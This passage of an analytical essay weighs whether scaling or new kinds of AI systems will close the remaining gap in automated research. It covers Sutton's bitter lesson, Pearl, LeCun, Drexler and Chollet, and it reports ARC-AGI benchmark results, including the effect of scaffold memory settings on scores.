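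A company can also choose to leave work to people or to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common starting point for new drugs. Scientists chose the targets and wrote the first prompt, and Claude did nearly all of the design work. Its designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside laboratories. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic kept the work off its most capable model. The company had blocked sensitive biology tasks on Claude Fable 5 and planned to open them to vetted users. If a biologist does such a task by hand while waiting for approval, that doesn't show that the model can't do it.

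The same caution applies to benchmarks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of TasteVal's eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data rather than as failures.

A model might predict the right dose of enterololin, a new antibiotic, for patients. That could make it easier to decide whether to run a trial, but a doctor, a company and a regulator would still have to approve the trial and answer for any harm.

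## Is the remaining gap a matter of scale or of a different kind of system?

A regulator would still have to approve a drug trial even if AI did every other part of the research. Better systems could close only the part of the gap that comes from work current systems do unreliably, such as judging whether a weak result matters or giving up a familiar explanation when the data contradict it. Some people expect larger models to do this work reliably, while others think it will take a different kind of system. They disagree partly about what counts as making a model larger.

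### What counts as scaling?

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This can teach the model to reason at length before it answers. Developers may also give it tools and a place to keep notes.

Scaling can be defined narrowly as more pretraining alone, or broadly as anything that puts more computation through the same type of network, as long as the network's parameters stay fixed after training.

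| Change | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A larger network and more text | Scaling | Scaling |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Different kind of system | Scaling |
| Tools and stored notes | Different kind of system | Scaling |
| Parameters that keep changing during use | Different kind of system | Different kind of system |

Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, show how much the definition of scaling matters. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020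 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came from a new method if scaling is defined narrowly, but from scaling if it is defined broadly.

Pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without the later reasoning methods still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The broad claim that scale will close the gap is hard to test, because nearly every recent advance counts as scaling. A more useful question is whether developers can close the gap by doing more of what they already do. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was a new method for language models in 2024, but doing twice as much of it for the next model is scaling.

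### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes four observations about the previous 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short run.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
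4. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which can make use of more and more computation.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. In the 1970s, speech-recognition programs that relied on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. Programs that relied on more computation later won in chess and Go too. He concludes that developers should build in general methods of discovery and leave out their own ideas about subjects such as space and symmetry.

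The video models that learned from clips alone how pendulums swing fit Sutton's advice. The network that rediscovered Newton's law of gravity doesn't, because people had built two of Newton's other laws into it. But Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, so the network's success is only weak evidence against him.

Many people read the essay as a reason to keep enlarging language models. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel described their view that language models are the only way anyone has found to turn enormous amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that these models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson,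 because they can absorb huge amounts of computation but learn from human writing, which is limited. He estimated that skill with language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton and his former student Javed base their alternative on the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything beforehand, so it has to keep learning wherever it works. The pneumonia records are a small example, since a model could hardly have learned in advance that one column used zero for a normal heart rate.

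Javed doesn't think artificial training data will solve this problem, because a person has to know which data to generate. TabPFN's history partly supports him, because its developers had to notice its weakness on new groups before they could add suitable tables to its training data.

Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. He was predicting from history, and he also told Patel that the bitter lesson needn't hold for the next 70 years.

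He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. They propose to give each parameter its own learning speed, so that most parameters barely change, and to keep adding units with random starting values. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that the system would also learn these speeds and plan with a world model. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to use these methods, so this would be a different kind of system by either definition.

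Sara Hooker, who founded Adaption Labs, has made a similar bet. She told Fortune (2026) that improvements would come from systems that adapt more cheaply to the task at hand, and no longer from simply building larger models.

Some of Sutton's criticism goes too far. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries, but an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture the month before. Sutton does treat mathematics as a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of known rules but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

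The same distinction shows a weakness in the bitter lesson. Cheaper computation lets a program play more games of Go, but it doesn't make laboratory experiments cheaper. An agent with a good world model could test ideas in the model first, as Sutton wants, but it would need real experiments to learn that model.

### Pearl, LeCun and the need for a model of the world

Judea Pearl argues that researchers mostly ask what would happen if somebody intervened, and that they generally can't answer such questions from observational data, as the causal hierarchy theorem shows. A system therefore needs a causal model as well as a way of finding patterns.

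That conclusion doesn't settle where the causal model comes from or what form it takes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a small network to predict text about interventions, and it acquired something that works like a causal model. Pearl accepted in 2023 that his restrictions don't apply to learning from text. So his argument shows that a system needs causal knowledge, but not that someone has to design a separate component for it.

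Pearl can fairly reply that agents in the CausalDS tests answered many questions the data couldn't settle. If an agent wrote its assumptions down as a causal diagram, an existing algorithm could check whether the data could answer the question. This is moderate evidence for giving agents such an algorithm, but they could use it as a tool without any change to the base model.

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants a larger change. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns a world model largely by watching, then plans by trying out actions inside it. The model would predict a summary of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

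In lectures in 2023, LeCun also argued that a system that writes one word at a time is bound to fail on long answers. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course, the chance that an answer of n words is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 words and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. But Patel describes models that detect partway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again. If a model corrects 99% of its mistakes, e falls to 0.00001, and a 10,000-word answer is correct about 90% of the time. OpenAI's model tried many different ideas before it disproved the unit distance conjecture, so it could evidently recover from false starts.

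The experiments on physical laws give LeCun only weak support. A transformer predicted orbits without finding Newton's law, but a few changes to its inputs and training brought it much closer to the law. The pendulum results count against him somewhat more strongly, because those models learned the effect of large swings from video clips alone. The pole-balancing systems showed that a component called a "world model" does not necessarily model the world accurately.

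LeCun has since founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop technology that handles the real world better than products like ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. The funding shows investors' confidence in LeCun but is not evidence that his design works.

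### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether general ability requires a general agent. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* starts from the idea that useful work consists of bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Specialised systems, which he calls services, can do these tasks. Developing a new service also consists of bounded tasks, so services can increasingly do that too. Together, the services could eventually do any job, although no single agent would do everything or pursue long-term goals of its own.

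This plan could assign one service to each step of the nine-step process of 1996, but the steps depend on one another. Cleaning the pneumonia records would not require a service to check admission policies, and the service that interpreted the asthma rule might not have information about how the records were cleaned. A general agent can follow a problem through every step. Drexler answers that planning and coordination can be services too.

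Osiris's genetics system had roughly this form, with a separate pattern finder and logic engine, but it provides little support for Drexler's view because the company reported no tested discovery. Most current agents are a compromise in which a general language model plans the work and uses narrow tools.

Developers have found reasons both to add specialised components and to remove them. Luebbert's database tool is fairly strong evidence that narrow tools are worth having for exact, repetitive jobs. But Edison dropped many of its specialised tools once base models could code well enough. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar change in a system that plays unfamiliar games, where one agent with 50 lines of instructions replaced a team of six specialists. These two cases suggest that dividing up the reasoning matters less as base models improve, although Google's Co-Scientist still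 divides it among several agents that all run on Gemini.

A general model with narrow tools combines elements of several positions. The base model is a general learner of the kind that advocates of scaling favour, and the tools are services in Drexler's sense. If one of the tools were an algorithm for causal questions, the system would also meet much of Pearl's demand.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

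Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can produce almost any skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence that a system will cope with a new one. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

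Suppose two programs each win 90% of their card games, one after a million practice games and the other after 20. They are equally skilled. But if someone changes the rules, the slower learner may need another million games.

Needing a lot of practice may not matter in card games, where a computer can get it easily, but Kosmos had data from only 17 mice when it investigated how cooling protects the brain. The tests with edited gene data also support Chollet's distinction fairly strongly. Agents scored well on the original files, but they followed altered data much better when codes hid the gene names, so part of their apparent skill came from memory.

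ARC Prize has published two further versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest scores:

| Version | What the solver must do | Early result | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Do the same with several interacting rules or steps | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
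| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing it | Below 1% (leading systems, March 2026) | 100% |

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes to solve one from the second. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before solving it. o3 came next, using long reasoning. All three methods do extra computation on each puzzle, which supports Chollet's emphasis on adapting to new tasks rather than on stored skill.

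Later gains may owe more to practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number code for colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

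Smaller systems of a different kind have also been tested on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for the simplest rule that fits the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is some evidence for combining symbolic and neural methods, but systems based on large language models have scored far higher.

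Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 87.22% from an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest chips. Separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another part of the system revised their answers. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a small system can solve a good share of the puzzles.

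### Learning the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. Thinking time doesn't affect the score.

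In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run at its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. By Chollet's kind of measure, it learned these games more efficiently than people do, if efficiency is measured only in actions and the cost of computing is ignored.

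But scores depended heavily on what the system could remember between moves:

| Base model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the GPT-5.6 result. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also deleted the oldest moves when the record of play grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted that such settings are fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and cost.

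More reasoning didn't make up for poor memory. In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. This improvement seems to come from a change in design rather than added computation, but the change may have restored something the base model already relied on, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

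The results clearly contradict any general claim that scaffolds hardly matter. The study of agents' traces found little effect, but it compared only two very similar scaffolds.

The base model mattered a lot too. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Scaling advocates would predict this steady improvement with little change to the scaffold. However, the scores don't separate the effect of larger models from that of new training methods or practice on similar games.

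Researchers can also use the games to test whether an agent needs an explicit world model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent that can write its theory of a game as a program, test it and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games, which shows that the approach can work but not that the program is necessary.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent on the 25 public games. All four could write and run code. The first described the rules in ordinary text. The second also had to write them as a working program, and the third had to keep simplifying that program. The fourth also had to check that its program reproduced everything the agent had seen so far.

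The version with checks always performed best, sometimes only narrowly, but it used far more resources. Simply requiring a program didn't always help. With GPT-5.5, the text-only version did better than the one that also had to write a program. Using a stronger base model or allowing more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the text-only version completed every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

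The experiment is therefore moderate evidence against the claim that agents need a separate, explicit world model, at least in small games. It also supports making agents test their theories against past observations. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its scores may not carry over to unseen games.

GPT-6 Astra often built something like a world model without being told to. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of controls, then used it to plan sequences of moves. When it could run code, it wrote a program to predict how patrols would move in a maze and compared the predictions with what happened. Astra appears to learn a model and then plan with it, which Sutton said in the 2026 podcast no AI system does. Its parameters stay fixed, though, so it keeps what it learns in one game only as long as it keeps its notes.

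ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as having general human-level intelligence, because ARC's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra seldom found the altered law of physics when researchers told it only to explore a simulated room. An ARC player sees the level number go up when it succeeds, but nothing in the room showed Astra that it had found anything important. This result fits Sutton's complaint about missing goals better than it fits a general inability to learn rules. But having a goal wasn't enough, since Astra still failed in most runs when it knew what to look for.

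Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.
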